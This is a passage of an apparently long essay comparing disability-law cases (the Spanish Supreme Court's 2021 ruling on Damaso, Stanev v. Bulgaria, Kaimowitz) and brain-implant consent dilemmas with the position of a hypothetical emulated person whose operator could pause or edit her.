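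Damaso lost his first appeal. The appeal court emphasised a stench that reached the landing and the entrance of the building, and thought his neighbours had no duty to put up with it. He then appealed to the Supreme Court. Law 8/2021 was about to take effect when its judges came to decide, so they asked the parties how it affected the case. Damaso repeated that he wanted no support, and added that the city could use whatever powers its social services had.

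On 8 September 2021, five days after the law took effect, the Tribunal Supremo cancelled the modification of his capacity, because Spanish courts may no longer make such orders. It then had to decide whether it could impose support on someone who refused it, and held that it could, for these reasons:

- The new law sends a case to a contested trial if the disabled person opposes any support. The trial would be pointless if the judge then had to do as the person wished.
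- The law tells judges to *atender* to the person's will, wishes and preferences in every case. The Spanish verb can mean to satisfy a wish or merely to take it into account. The court chose the second meaning for cases with a good reason to depart from the first.
- Damaso's refusal was itself an effect of his disorder, which kept him from seeing that he was ill or needed help.
- To leave him alone out of respect for his stated will would be "social cruelty". Without the disorder, the court reasoned, he would agree to prevent his own degradation.

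The court made the regional social services Damaso's *curador* and allowed them to enter and clean his home. It also told them to secure medical care for his disorder, which the first judge had not ordered. They must try to win his cooperation and may override him only where strictly necessary, and a court must review the arrangement every six months. Damaso had appealed against a cleaning order, and the ruling left his legal capacity formally intact but imposed compulsory treatment as well as cleaning.

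### Guardianship renamed?

*La guarda de hecho a la ...* reports that the judgment caused some unease among Spanish disability associations, especially those concerned with mental health. Their unease is understandable, because the same public body would enter the same flat to do the same work as before, with only its title changed from guardian to *curador*. The court accepted that the service would have to replace Damaso's will on these matters for as long as he refused. This is substitute decision-making by the Committee's definition, since the court appointed the decision-maker against his will.

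The argument about insight is the most troubling part. If Damaso had accepted the cleaners, the court would have had his consent, but it treated his refusal as a symptom. Nothing he said in his own favour could have counted, however coherent, even though the judges agreed that his reasoning was largely unaffected.

The defence is stronger than this suggests. The order covered only Damaso's flat and his disorder. He kept control of his savings and properties, which a traditional guardian might have taken over immediately. He apparently could not smell what everyone else in the building could, so he was refusing help with a problem he did not know he had. According to the judgment, some of the neighbours had once been his friends. A visitor who accepts such a man's refusal and leaves may be respecting his autonomy, but may also be glad of an excuse not to help. Bregaglio Lazarte and Constantino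 Caycho, who do not defend guardianship, would allow compulsory support in exceptional cases where a person has to carry out a legal act and cannot understand it. Damaso's case does not fit that exception very well, since he understood the proceedings and opposed them.

The critics are right about the label, but that does not mean the city should have left him among the rubbish. A council can deal with a flat that endangers the neighbours' health regardless of the occupant's identity or diagnosis, and Damaso had invited the authorities to use their ordinary powers, an offer the court did not discuss. Cleaning the flat under those powers would have solved the neighbours' problem without a ruling on his mental condition. It would have done nothing for his health, but since he was found to be in no immediate danger, compulsory treatment needed a better justification than it got.

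In its last argument, the court asked what Damaso would want without the disorder. It was in effect deciding his best interests, although the question also makes the argument look like best interpretation. The judges used almost nothing about Damaso himself and assumed that he would want what nearly everybody wants. They did not ask how he had lived at 40, whether he had always been thrifty to the point of eccentricity, or what his former friends remembered. This reasoning will seem convincing whenever the judge finds the person's way of life degrading.

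The same court has shown more respect for wishes that people recorded in advance. Serrano and de Borja, in *La Convención de las Naciones Unidas sobre los derecho de las personas*, group the Oviedo judgment with cases on other severe disorders, such as paranoid schizophrenia, and contrast them with two rulings of October and November 2021 in which the person's will prevailed. In the first, the Supreme Court ruled after two lower courts had disregarded a notarised document about who should provide support. A Spaniard who fears ending up like Damaso would be wise to record his wishes with a notary early, but someone who does not believe he has a problem is unlikely to do so.

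### The Committee's verdict so far

The Committee has judged only the Peruvian law. In its 2023 findings, as the International Disability Alliance reproduces them, it objected that hardly anyone applies the decree, but did not ask Peru to rewrite it. Peru had no strategy for implementing the system, had spent too little on the specialist teams that advise judges, and had not revoked the guardianship orders made before 2018. Relatives and officials went on deciding for people informally. The Committee asked for a way to complain about notaries who turn disabled people away. It also criticised the Criminal Code for treating people with "mental retardation" as unable to consent to sex. That is hard to reconcile with the Civil Code, which lets them sell a house.

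The Committee last reviewed Colombia in 2016 and Spain in 2019, according to the Alliance's list of September 2025, so both reviews predate the reforms. The Committee would probably not approve of the Oviedo judgment. The UN's deputy human rights chief was still speaking of first steps in August 2026, eight years after the Peruvian decree.

### When the operator keeps the records

If the translator were damaged, a court trying to interpret her will might have far better material than any Peruvian judge has had. Her operator may have kept every conversation, along with saved versions of her from before the damage. Someone could run one of those versions and ask it, but it would also be a person and might object to being switched off afterwards. If the operator has merely paused her, the court should have her restarted and ask her, because a real effort to get an answer must come before any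 interpretation. Otherwise an operator could silence her and then offer to explain what she would have said. If she is too badly damaged to answer, the operator can still alter the records or choose which ones the court sees, and it may have more at stake than the man who explained what his brother meant by "home". The court would therefore need copies that somebody independent had held since before the damage. It should also hear from friends and clients who do not run on the operator's machines, since the operator cannot edit their memories.

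## Care institutions that decide for their residents: Stanev v. Bulgaria

If an operator became the translator's guardian, the company that could pause her would also decide whether she could sue over being paused. Rusi Stanev, a Bulgarian diagnosed with schizophrenia, was in a similar position. He spent more than eight years in a remote care home, and its director became his guardian. The fullest account of his case is *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012), a judgment by the Grand Chamber, the largest panel of judges at the European Court of Human Rights. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights. At the time, Bulgaria had signed the UN disability convention but had not ratified it.

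### The road to Pastra

Stanev was born in 1956 and lived in Ruse. In 1990 a medical panel found him unfit to work because of his illness, but not in need of assistance. Ten years later, two relatives asked the regional prosecutor to have him declared legally incapable. Witnesses told the court that he had sold his possessions, begged, and spent his money on drink. The judges interviewed him, decided that he was not ill enough for full guardianship, and put him under partial guardianship.

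On paper, Stanev kept a good deal of his legal capacity. He could make everyday transactions and spend what he earned, but he needed his guardian's consent for any other legal act, such as signing a contract or hiring a lawyer. The guardian could not sign for him, so these contracts needed both signatures to be valid.

Stanev's relatives refused to be his guardians, so in May 2002 the city council gave the job to R.P., one of its officers. Six days later, without having met him, she asked social services to place him in a home for people with mental disorders. On 10 December she signed an agreement with a home near the village of Pastra, in the Rila mountains. The agreement did not name him, and he did not know it existed. An ambulance drove him the 400 kilometres to Pastra that day, and nobody told him why he was going or for how long.

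The home took Stanev's whole disability pension, kept 80 per cent for its services and put the rest aside for his personal expenses. He shared a room of 16 square metres with four other men, slept in his coat in winter and could use the bathroom once a week. The staff handed washed clothes to whichever resident came along. He needed the director's permission to walk to the village, eight kilometres away down a dirt track, where he did odd jobs at the restaurant. The management kept his identity papers. When he overstayed a visit to Ruse in 2006, the director asked the police to find him and send him back. The police found him but had no power to move him, and staff from the home apparently fetched him.

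### The director as guardian

R.P.'s appointment ended three weeks after she placed Stanev in the Pastra home, and for more than two years he had no guardian. On 2 February 2005 the local council appointed the home's director as his guardian. Stanev's lawyer learned this seven months later, when she wrote to ask the council to find him a guardian.

The same man now decided when Stanev could go out, held his identity papers, ran the home that received his pension, and helped write the yearly report on his social skills. Bulgarian law already barred anyone with a conflict of interest from being a guardian, but the mayor decided whether a conflict existed. After a visit in 2006, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee urged Bulgaria to stop appointing care home employees as residents' guardians.

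Stanev tried four ways of getting out of guardianship:

1. **The prosecutor.** In November 2004 his lawyer asked the public prosecutor to apply for the return of his legal capacity. The prosecutor refused, relying on the opinions of doctors, the director and the home's social worker. Two more senior prosecutors agreed.
2. **The mayor.** In September 2005 the mayor refused to bring a case, and cited the same opinions and the prosecutor's refusal.
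3. **The district court.** Stanev's lawyer challenged the mayor's decision. The mayor's representative objected that the guardian had not signed the form authorising her to act. The director told the judges that he did not oppose the application, but that Stanev's pension was too small to live on and the home was the best place for him. The court accepted this as his consent and then dismissed the case, because the director could apply for Stanev's release himself.
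4. **The director.** Stanev said he had asked him several times, and that the director always refused.

Stanev's letters had to pass through the home, since the staff would not give him envelopes and told him to hand over the loose pages for them to post. The hospital doctors who examined him in 2005 wrote that he was unaware of his illness and wanted to leave at all costs. His lawyers argued that the authorities had treated his wish to leave as a symptom, much as Spain's Supreme Court later treated Damaso's refusal of help. In 2006, a psychiatrist his lawyer had brought in thought that the diagnosis no longer fitted and that the home was damaging his health. The psychiatrist also recorded that the home's director believed Stanev could live outside, although the home had called this impossible in its own reports.

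Very few people had a judge consider restoring their legal capacity. The Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, collected figures from eight regional courts for 2002 to 2009. In that period, the courts removed legal capacity from 677 people and received 36 applications to restore it, of which ten had succeeded in full.

### What the Grand Chamber decided

The judges were unanimous on every violation they found.

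| Article of the European Convention | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 § 1 | Liberty | Violation. Bulgarian law required Stanev's consent to the placement, and the psychiatric report was more than two years old |
| 5 § 4 | Review of detention by a court | Violation. He had no way to bring the placement itself before a judge |
| 5 § 5 | Compensation for unlawful detention | Violation. Bulgarian law gave him no enforceable claim |
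| 3 | Inhuman or degrading treatment | Violation. He lived in degrading conditions for about seven years, until a renovation in late 2009 |
| 13, with 3 | An effective remedy | Violation. He could not get compensation for those conditions |
| 6 § 1 | Access to a court | Violation. He could not apply directly to regain his legal capacity |
| 8 | Private life and home | Not examined, by 13 votes to four |

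The Court awarded him 15,000 euros, and he had asked for 64,000.

Bulgaria mainly argued that Stanev had been free to leave. The Court replied that a person can be detained even in an unlocked building if he is confined there and has not validly consented. It found that Stanev was confined because of the rules on leave, his missing papers, the distance from Ruse and the home's control of his money. Nobody had asked for his consent. The Court held that lacking legal capacity does not necessarily stop a person from understanding his situation, and that protective measures should follow the wishes of people who can express them as far as possible. But it also accepted that someone else's wishes may sometimes validly replace those of a person with impaired faculties, a position the UN Committee rejects.

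The ruling would help the translator only in part. An operator that had sole control of her communications could not defend itself by showing that she was not locked in. But the Court relied heavily on public officials having taken every step, from R.P.'s first request to the running of the home. It did not decide what a state owes to someone whose family places him in a home by private agreement, which looks more like a contract with a private operator. Her best argument would be another principle the Court repeated, that states must take reasonable steps to prevent detention they know about or ought to know about.

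The four dissenters agreed with all the violations and objected only that the Court had not examined Article 8. Judges Tulkens, Spielmann and Laffranque wanted it to consider whether states must review guardianships automatically, especially for people who cannot start a review themselves. Judge Kalaydjieva went further and called private life the primary issue in the case. Stanev's guardian ran the home and could block any lawsuit Stanev might bring, including one against the home. Kalaydjieva thought the majority had failed to examine the lack of safeguards against this conflict of interest.

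She was right about the gap, because direct access to a court helps only someone who can find a lawyer, and Stanev found his by luck. MDAC, whose lawyers represented him, reports in *A tribute to Rusi Stanev* that the Helsinki Committee met him during a monitoring visit to Pastra. A resident who missed that visit would have had the same right but no way to use it. Automatic review would also cover that resident, as well as an emulated person whose operator had paused her.

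### Stanev and Bulgarian law after 2012

The Court told Bulgaria to find out whether Stanev wanted to stay at Pastra. ESCR-Net's *Stanev v. Bulgaria, App. No. 36760/06, European Court of Human Rights* says that in 2013 the authorities reported moving him to a new place with his agreement. But MDAC's *Following his victory in Europe, Rusi Stanev returns to court in Bulgaria* says that nobody consulted him, and that the new place was a closed group home on the grounds of a psychiatric institution, where he had even less freedom. Neither the government nor his own lawyers were neutral, but a man who had spent years trying to leave one institution is unlikely to have knowingly chosen a stricter one.

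Stanev got a flat in May 2013 through his own efforts, and relied on friends for help because the state offered none. He still had a guardian, by then a civil servant, and asked a regional court to restore his legal capacity under Article 12 of the UN convention, which Bulgaria had ratified in 2012. MDAC reports that he was still under guardianship when he died at 61, and that he had been homeless at times and had spoken about his case around Europe.

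Judging by his year of birth, he died in 2017 or 2018. In October 2017 Bulgaria changed the law, and people under partial guardianship can now go directly to court to regain their capacity, according to a Council of Europe factsheet. Before then, in 2015 and 2016, another man had tried to regain his capacity, and his case later reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria*. Bulgaria's highest civil court seems to have accepted that he could apply directly, but the two lower courts that had ordered and upheld Stanev's guardianship kept applying the old rule.

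In March 2026 the Committee of Ministers, the body of governments that supervises compliance with judgments, moved the case from enhanced to standard supervision, according to the Council of Europe's *Bulgaria* page. The Committee welcomed better hygiene and material conditions in the homes, and asked how Bulgaria would keep enough staff to prevent neglect from returning.

### A home where most residents could sign for themselves

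In paragraph 46 of General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities describes Stanev's situation as common. Directors of institutions often hold their residents' legal capacity, which gives the institution all power over them. To avoid this concentration of power, British Columbia and Sweden try to keep supporters independent of services. The Committee wants states to restore residents' legal capacity and move people out of institutions. It adds that where a person chooses to live should not affect their right to support.

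The Pastra home is good evidence that restoring legal capacity would not be enough. Of its 73 residents in April 2009, 23 had no legal capacity and two had partial capacity, but the other 48, about two thirds, had full capacity. Interights, a human rights organisation that intervened in the case, told the Court that homes of this kind in central and eastern Europe applied the same restrictions to everyone, whatever their legal status, and that people might accept a place because the alternative was homelessness. If the translator had full legal capacity but only one operator could run her, she would be more like those 48 residents than like Stanev.

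In its guidelines on closing institutions, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities identifies an institution by how its residents live rather than by its building. The signs include having to share assistants with other residents, having little or no influence over who those assistants are, and being isolated from community life. The Committee also tells states to stop admitting people to institutions and to refrain from renovating them. This is hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe's praise for better conditions. Men who sleep in their coats need heating before anyone can find them flats, but renovating a home makes it harder for a government to close.

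### Hiring the people who help

Article 19 of the UN convention gives disabled people the right to choose where and with whom they live, and lists personal assistance among the services they should be able to get. The Committee defined personal assistance in General Comment No. 5, published in 2017. Under its definition, the state pays according to the person's needs, and the person controls the money. She decides who helps her, when and how, and can employ the assistants herself or buy the service from a provider. She can also dismiss them. Nobody should have to share an assistant unless they agree.

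Sweden has had a scheme of this kind since 1994, separate from the personal ombuds. For example, an accountant with a muscle disease may be unable to get out of bed alone. Under the rules of the early 2020s, the state pays for her assistance if she needs more than 20 hours of help a week with basic matters such as washing, dressing and eating. A state insurance agency counts the hours, and she qualifies if she needs three and a half a day, or 24.5 a week. The agency then adds time for other things she cannot do unaided, such as cooking, travelling to work and seeing friends. If it grants her 100 hours a week, at a little over 300 kronor an hour, she has about 1.6 million kronor a year for wages, payroll taxes and the cost of finding staff. Her own income makes no difference. She interviews the assistants, draws up the rota, and tells them how she wants things done, such as having her shower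 before breakfast.

The limits are strict. If the assessor allowed her 45 minutes less a day, she would fall to 19.25 hours and have to turn to her municipality instead. Swedish courts have read "basic" needs narrowly, and some people have lost their assistance when the agency reassessed them. Someone who first applies after retirement age gets nothing, which would exclude the bus driver. People in group homes cannot use the scheme either.

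A man with an intellectual disability may be unable to interview assistants or plan their rota. In the Swedish cooperative JAG, whose members have intellectual as well as physical disabilities, each member has a "service guarantor" who knows him well, organises the assistants and is responsible for the quality of their work. If he pushes his plate away whenever one assistant feeds him but laughs with another, the guarantor can change the rota. British Columbia's law accepts similar signs of approval and disapproval when an adult chooses a representative. The danger is that a guarantor gradually arranges the man's days to suit the staff, so that his own home becomes a small institution.

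Stanev's lawyers told the European Court of Human Rights that Bulgarian law already provided for personal assistance, but that nobody had considered it for him. Bulgaria now has a separate Personal Assistance Act. Fakti.bg's *New Rules Proposed for TELK Assessments* reports that members of parliament proposed amending the Act but withdrew their bill after public pressure.

### Dependence without a director

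The accountant depends on other people far more than Stanev did. She would be stuck in bed without assistance, while doctors had found that he needed none. Yet she can visit another city when she likes, and he needed permission to walk to the village. Stanev lost control over his life because one institution held his money, his papers and his right to go to court, and he had no say in how it used them. Dependence cannot explain the loss, since the accountant is more dependent and keeps control by directing the people she depends on.

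This may make her sound freer than she is. If an assistant ignores her at three in the morning, her right to dismiss him does not get her turned over in bed. She also depends on an agency that can cut her hours, and some assistants do abuse the disabled people they work for. But neither the assistant nor the agency controls her pension, chooses her friends, or can stop her from calling a lawyer in the morning. She can also replace a bad assistant, perhaps within days if she has a reserve list and the town has people looking for work.

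Paying for a service gives you control only if you can stop and pay somebody else. The translator earns money and pays her operator, as the accountant pays her assistants, but Stanev also paid for Pastra, with four fifths of his pension, without gaining that control. The accountant could dismiss all her assistants and get through the next day with great difficulty, whereas the translator would stop running if she dismissed her only host and no other host took her. A right to move would not help her if no other host existed.

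A person can depend completely on a single supplier without it having this much control over their life. A man who uses a ventilator at home may have only one electricity network to connect to, and a power cut could kill him. But the law can forbid the company to disconnect him, and the company has no say in when he gets up or whom he sees. An operator could be in a similar position if it had a duty to keep the translator running and no means of reading or changing her mind.

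The second condition matters as much as the first, because an operator that can edit the accountant can also choose the instructions she gives it. An assistant who dislikes her instructions can ignore them, argue or resign, but he cannot change what she wants.

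## Consent to changes in one's own brain: psychosurgery and implants

Doctors can already change what a person wants by cutting or stimulating the brain, though far more crudely than an operator could by editing an emulated person. It is hard to say whose agreement makes this permissible. A man detained in Michigan volunteered for brain surgery, a Dutchman with Parkinson's disease chose an implant that made him manic, and a woman with epilepsy lost an implant she had come to see as part of herself.

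### A volunteer at Ionia State Hospital

In 1955 a Michigan court committed a man to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He had been charged with murdering and raping a student nurse at another hospital, where he was a patient, but he never stood trial. Seventeen years later two doctors at a state clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, picked him for a study of uncontrollable aggression. Three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court describe his case in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), where they call him John Doe.

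The doctors wanted to study 24 detained men, comparing a drug that acts on male hormones with surgery on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that plays a part in anger. Doe was the only suitable candidate for surgery in the state's mental hospitals. Surgeons would put fine wires into his brain, record its electrical activity, and pass weak currents through the wires to see whether this set off his rages. If they traced the rages to a small area, they would destroy that area with an electrical current.

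Doe signed a form that listed infection, bleeding, paralysis, difficulty with speech and thinking, and a remote chance of death. It did not mention blunted emotions or apathy, which the judges later counted among the effects of such surgery and which a patient might not complain of afterwards. His parents also signed, but they testified that they had agreed only to the wires. One committee approved the science, and another, made up of a law professor, a monsignor and an accountant, approved his consent.

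In January 1973, shortly before the first operation, a man named Kaimowitz learned of the plan, alerted the *Detroit Free Press* and went to court. The state stopped funding the study. In March the judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and they later ordered his release. They still decided whether any detained patient could consent to experimental psychosurgery, because the state could have revived the study.

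### Competent, knowing and voluntary

The judges took guidance from the Nuremberg Code, ten rules for experiments on people that an American military tribunal set out when it judged Nazi doctors. They held that valid consent must pass three tests:

- **Competence.** The patient must be able to understand the operation and its risks rationally. The judges accepted that a detained man might be intelligent enough, but they thought that confinement itself weakens the ability to choose, because the staff make most decisions. Doe testified how extraordinary it was for a doctor to ask what he preferred.
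- **Knowledge.** The patient must know what the surgeons will do and what it may do to him. The judges found that nobody knew enough about this operation to tell him. Rodin had consulted Vernon Mark, a leading advocate of psychosurgery, who said that it was unethical to operate on the amygdala of people without epilepsy. That was two months before Doe signed, and the form did not mention it.
- **Voluntariness.** The patient must be free of force, deceit and pressure.

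Doe failed the third test because the people who wanted his consent also controlled his life. His release might depend on pleasing them, as might a lamp in his room or permission to go on a picnic with his family, so he could feel pressure to agree even if nobody threatened him. He admitted that he had agreed partly to show the doctors he was cooperative. The head of the state's mental health department testified that detained patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear.

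On 12 January 1973, while Doe was waiting to have the wires implanted, the law professor asked whether he would want psychosurgery if he were not confined. Doe said yes, if tests showed that it would help. After his release he withdrew his consent. One man's change of mind proves little, and by then he had also had the chance to hear about the dangers. But although the professor had asked the right question and Doe's first answer sounded honest, that answer poorly predicted what he wanted once he was free.

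The three tests are not equally convincing. The second gives no reason to single out people in detention, because if nobody understands an operation, a free patient cannot knowingly agree to it either. The first is hard to reconcile with the judges' holding that detained patients can consent to accepted brain surgery. If confinement makes a man unable to choose, he should also be unable to consent to having a tumour removed. The judges could answer that they demand more certainty about consent when an operation is dangerous, experimental and irreversible. Even so, their argument rests mainly on voluntariness.

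The judges added two constitutional grounds. They reasoned that freedom of speech would mean little without the freedom to generate ideas, which this kind of surgery can damage, and that if the right to privacy covers the marital bed, it must also cover a person's mind. These rights restrain the state, so they may not restrain a private company that runs emulated persons. The judges also limited their ruling to the medical knowledge of 1973, and accepted that detained patients might one day be able to consent to such surgery if it became established and someone reviewed their consent.

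In *Aden v. Younger*, a California appeal court called the Michigan ruling "instructive and persuasive". A national commission preferred controls to a ban. It recommended that doctors use psychosurgery only to meet an individual patient's health needs, under strict limits and with extra safeguards for prisoners, minors and people in mental institutions (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research*, 1977).

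### Paragraph 42 against the Michigan court

Four decades later, in paragraph 42 of General Comment No. 1, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities condemned forced psychiatric and other medical treatment as a breach of four rights in the convention: equal recognition before the law, personal integrity, freedom from torture, and freedom from violence, exploitation and abuse. The Committee recommended that decisions about a person's physical or mental integrity require that person's free and informed consent. States must also provide accurate information about the options, including non-medical ones, and access to independent support.

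Both the Committee and the Michigan judges would stop a surgeon from operating on Doe against his will, and neither would let his parents consent for him. They disagree about whether his own consent is effective. For the Committee, he keeps his legal capacity at all times, so nobody may tell him that his decision has no effect. The judges ruled that his consent had no effect. Although they let nobody decide in his place, they removed his legal agency for one decision, which is a feature of substitute decision-making under the Committee's corrected definition.

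A defender of paragraph 42 can argue that the judges' ban addressed the wrong problem. Doe was under pressure because the state had locked him up, and the Committee regards such detention as arbitrary. On this view, the state should release him and then ask again, which is roughly what happened. A ban on everyone in his category also applies to patients who would choose the surgery in any circumstances, and leaves them detained and untreated.

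The judges' best reply is that the paragraph itself requires free consent. "Free" must rule out some kinds of consent, and an obvious candidate is consent from a man whose release may depend on giving it. Courts will not release most detained patients in time, and brain cells do not grow back. This reply does not rest on Doe's diagnosis and would apply to anyone whose daily life was controlled by the people asking for consent. It is therefore easier to reconcile with the Committee's insistence on equal treatment than the argument about competence is.

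The two positions nearly agree in Doe's case, because somebody could end his dependence and ask him again. The translator will always run on some machine, so nobody can do this for her. If dependence on an operator voids her consent, she can never agree to an edit, even one that repairs a fault in her memory. If her consent is enough, the operator has many ways of getting it. The commission's 1977 approach, consent with additional checks, is more workable than either. But two committees reviewed and approved Doe's case, so the checks would have to look for something other than a signature and a sensible answer.

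### Asked with the stimulator off

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to an implanted device that sends electrical pulses. The treatment can relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man who became manic after three years with a stimulator. He behaved chaotically, believed he was a great man and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug did not help.

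When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting in between. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well.

The doctors asked him to decide about his treatment while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and, in accordance with his wishes, was committed to a psychiatric hospital. Many people would have expected a lucid man to choose to stay lucid, and someone deciding in his best interests might well have made that choice for him.

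Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, notes that it is still hard to say whether doctors should seek consent with stimulation on or off. He also notes that two philosophers read the same case differently, Kraemer as more about authenticity and Glannon as a question of autonomy. If the man had given opposite answers in the two states, the Committee's approach would not have settled the matter either, because he would have had full legal capacity in both.

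One reason to prefer the answer he gave with the stimulator off, apart from any test of competence, is that the mania he was choosing could not have directly produced it. He was still influenced by his memory of years of stimulation and by lying helpless in bed when he answered. But that pressure came from his disease, and his doctors had no obvious interest in which ward he went to. There would be more reason to doubt his answer if the manufacturer had chosen the setting at which he gave it and was paid for every month of use. The translator's operator has much finer controls than a stimulator offers, and usually has an interest in the answer.

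### An implant that became part of its owner

The third case concerns a device that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely, so that they could take medicine or stop what they were doing. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed the first six people to try it, and report in *Embodiment and Estrangement* that four felt more in control of their daily lives. One of the four described fusing with the device and having a new identity. The researchers acknowledge that six people are too few to generalise from.

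Gilbert and colleagues have also reported on Patient R, a participant who lost her implant after the company that made it failed. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) quote her describing the implant surgeons removed as "a part of me" that nobody could replace. Participants in such trials may sign a form saying that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. Zhao and Lin ask whether that signature still binds someone for whom the device has become a means of acting in the world.

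Zhao and Lin ask whether the participant gave informed and voluntary consent at the start, and whether her consent to removal keeps its authority once she has lived with the device, since she could not have known beforehand what losing it would be like. Her initial consent can be valid even if her consent to removal has lost its authority. Zhao and Lin recommend that researchers ask for consent again at intervals, keep an ethics committee involved for as long as the implant is in place, and treat leaving a study as a separate decision from having the device removed. The question will soon affect more people, because in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface for ordinary clinical use.

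Others would give the patient a firmer right. According to *The ethics of explantation*, someone whose implant performs a function in her body has a strong claim to keep it, much as she would an organ, even if she received it in a trial. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers whether such a device can be part of a mind. If it can, removing it interferes with the patient's mental integrity, and paragraph 42 requires her consent. The wider literature has paid little attention to these questions. Only 12 per cent of the studies in the systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* touched on autonomy when they discussed removal, and seven made identity an integral part of the discussion.

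None of these rights would make a bankrupt company repair the implant or replace its battery. Patient R survived the loss of her implant, but if the translator's operator failed and nobody else took over running her, a right to keep the hardware would not help her without electricity and someone to maintain it.

Honouring Patient R's wish to keep the implant also raises a difficulty, because the implant helped to create the wish. If that does not matter, it is unclear why anyone should discount the wishes of an edited emulated person. The two cases seem to differ in how the wish arose. Patient R's device gave her warnings, and she came to live more confidently by relying on them, but nobody had designed the device to make her want to keep it. This could easily have turned out otherwise, as it did for most of the first six patients, who reported no such fusion with their devices.

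### The will and the wish of the moment

The psychiatrist Szmukler would normally let a person's lasting will prevail over a passing preference. Suppose the Dutch patient, while manic, wants to buy a sailing boat with money his wife needs for the rent. That is a preference, and if he has provided for his family all his life, it goes against his will. On this view, a nurse who delays the purchase is helping him, even if he shouts at her. But he also chose the stimulator with a clear mind and knew what it did to him, so his will included living in a state where he would keep having preferences that went against it. This makes sense of his committal, because he needed people who would leave the stimulator on but stop him from ruining himself while manic.

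A court infers a person's will from what he has said and done over the years, so the method works only if memories and documents are reliable. An edit could give the translator a new value, such as loyalty to her operator, that she felt as deeply as any of her others. A year later the value would also be stable, and it might even fit well with the rest if the edit had been made carefully. A court applying Szmukler's distinction would then protect the operator's edit against her own passing doubts, unless it could find out what she had valued before.

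### Directives against one's future self

People who expect their wishes to change can try to decide in advance. *Advance decision-making in mental health* gives the example of a person with bipolar disorder and a heart problem. When she becomes manic, she typically stops recognizing that she is manic but still knows about her heart problem. So while she is well, she has to expect that she will object to psychiatric treatment, and she may want to bind herself with a directive that overrides the objection.

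The case for letting her do so is that each past episode has taught her what helps, and after each one she has been able to look back on the treatment. The case against is that the woman who objects is the one who will have to take the tablets. The Committee supports advance planning for times when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, but it also wants their decisions respected in a crisis. A manic woman can still communicate, so on the most natural reading of the Comment, her directive would apply if she were in a coma but not if she refused the treatment.

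Dementia is harder, because the person never recovers enough to say whether the directive was right. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* discusses a 74-year-old Dutch woman, called Mrs Cornel, whose mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis, Mrs Cornel asked in writing for euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home. By 2016 she had severe dementia and did not seem to understand that her doctor was about to end her life. Prosecutors charged the doctor, Marinou Arends, with a lesser offence and, in the alternative, murder. A district court acquitted her, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

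The directive's wording was part of the difficulty. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* quotes its request for euthanasia "when I think the time is right". This could be read as leaving the timing to a woman who could no longer judge it, or as the natural phrasing of someone whose wish was otherwise clear. A directive written for the translator would need to specify who decides that its conditions apply, because the operator would want to make that decision.

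*Bioethical implications of end-of-life decision-making in patients with dementia* explains that under Dutch law an advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, but an advance request does not oblige them to act. This distinction suits the translator, who could refuse in advance any edit to her memories of other people or to her attitude towards her operator. The operator would only have to refrain from making the edit, whereas granting Mrs Cornel's request required a doctor to end the life of someone who could not confirm it.

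The translator may later say that she has changed her mind. If she has thought about it and come to a different view, she should be able to cancel the refusal, because otherwise she would be bound forever by a decision she made when she was younger. But the refusal is meant to protect her from an operator who edits her into cancelling it. Her words will be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which has happened.

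### Approval before and after an edit

The cases lead to an argument about what an emulated person's approval can prove. No court has considered this argument, and it goes beyond the disability convention.

1. **Approval after an edit proves little.** An edit can change what a person approves of, including the edit itself. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that the translator would or would not have wanted a certain edit. If the edit leaves 99 people in 100 pleased with it whether or not they would have wanted it, her pleasure leaves the chances where they were, at fifty-fifty.
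2. **Approval before an edit is better evidence.** The edit has not happened yet, so it cannot have produced the approval. This is why it mattered that the Dutch patient answered with the stimulator off.
3. **But an earlier edit may have produced it.** The translator's agreement on Tuesday counts for little if someone made her more agreeable on Monday. Approval in advance therefore counts only if earlier edits did not shape it.
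4. **She cannot establish this herself.** She may not have noticed the earlier edit, or may no longer remember it. The operator's logs could settle the matter, but the operator can change them.
5. **A court therefore needs a record that the operator cannot alter.** It would have to show both what she wanted at various times and what anyone had done to her in between.

The first step conflicts with a common way of judging brain implants. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, an article on the ethics of deep brain stimulation in psychiatry, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out that a divorce or a bereavement can also change how people see themselves. They think the ethical question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This test is sensible for a stimulator, because surgeons cannot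 aim the device at the patient's opinion of it. But an operator could include gratitude for the edit in every edit to an emulated person, and the test would reward the operator for doing so.

The fact that an edited person acts deliberately does not rule out that her operator chose the outcome. Richter discusses a good person whom someone has brainwashed into doing something bad. This person acts on her own beliefs and desires, and Richter maintains that she is still autonomous in choosing her means and goals, though we would not hold her morally responsible. Similarly, the translator could read a contract carefully, sign it because she wanted to, and be able to explain why, even if the operator had chosen the outcome.

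The record also has to start before the translator first runs, because the operator may already have edited the scan by then. The woman whose brain was scanned could leave a statement with a notary before the scan. If the translator were later damaged, the statement would also help a court reach the best interpretation of her will.

### Five evenings a week

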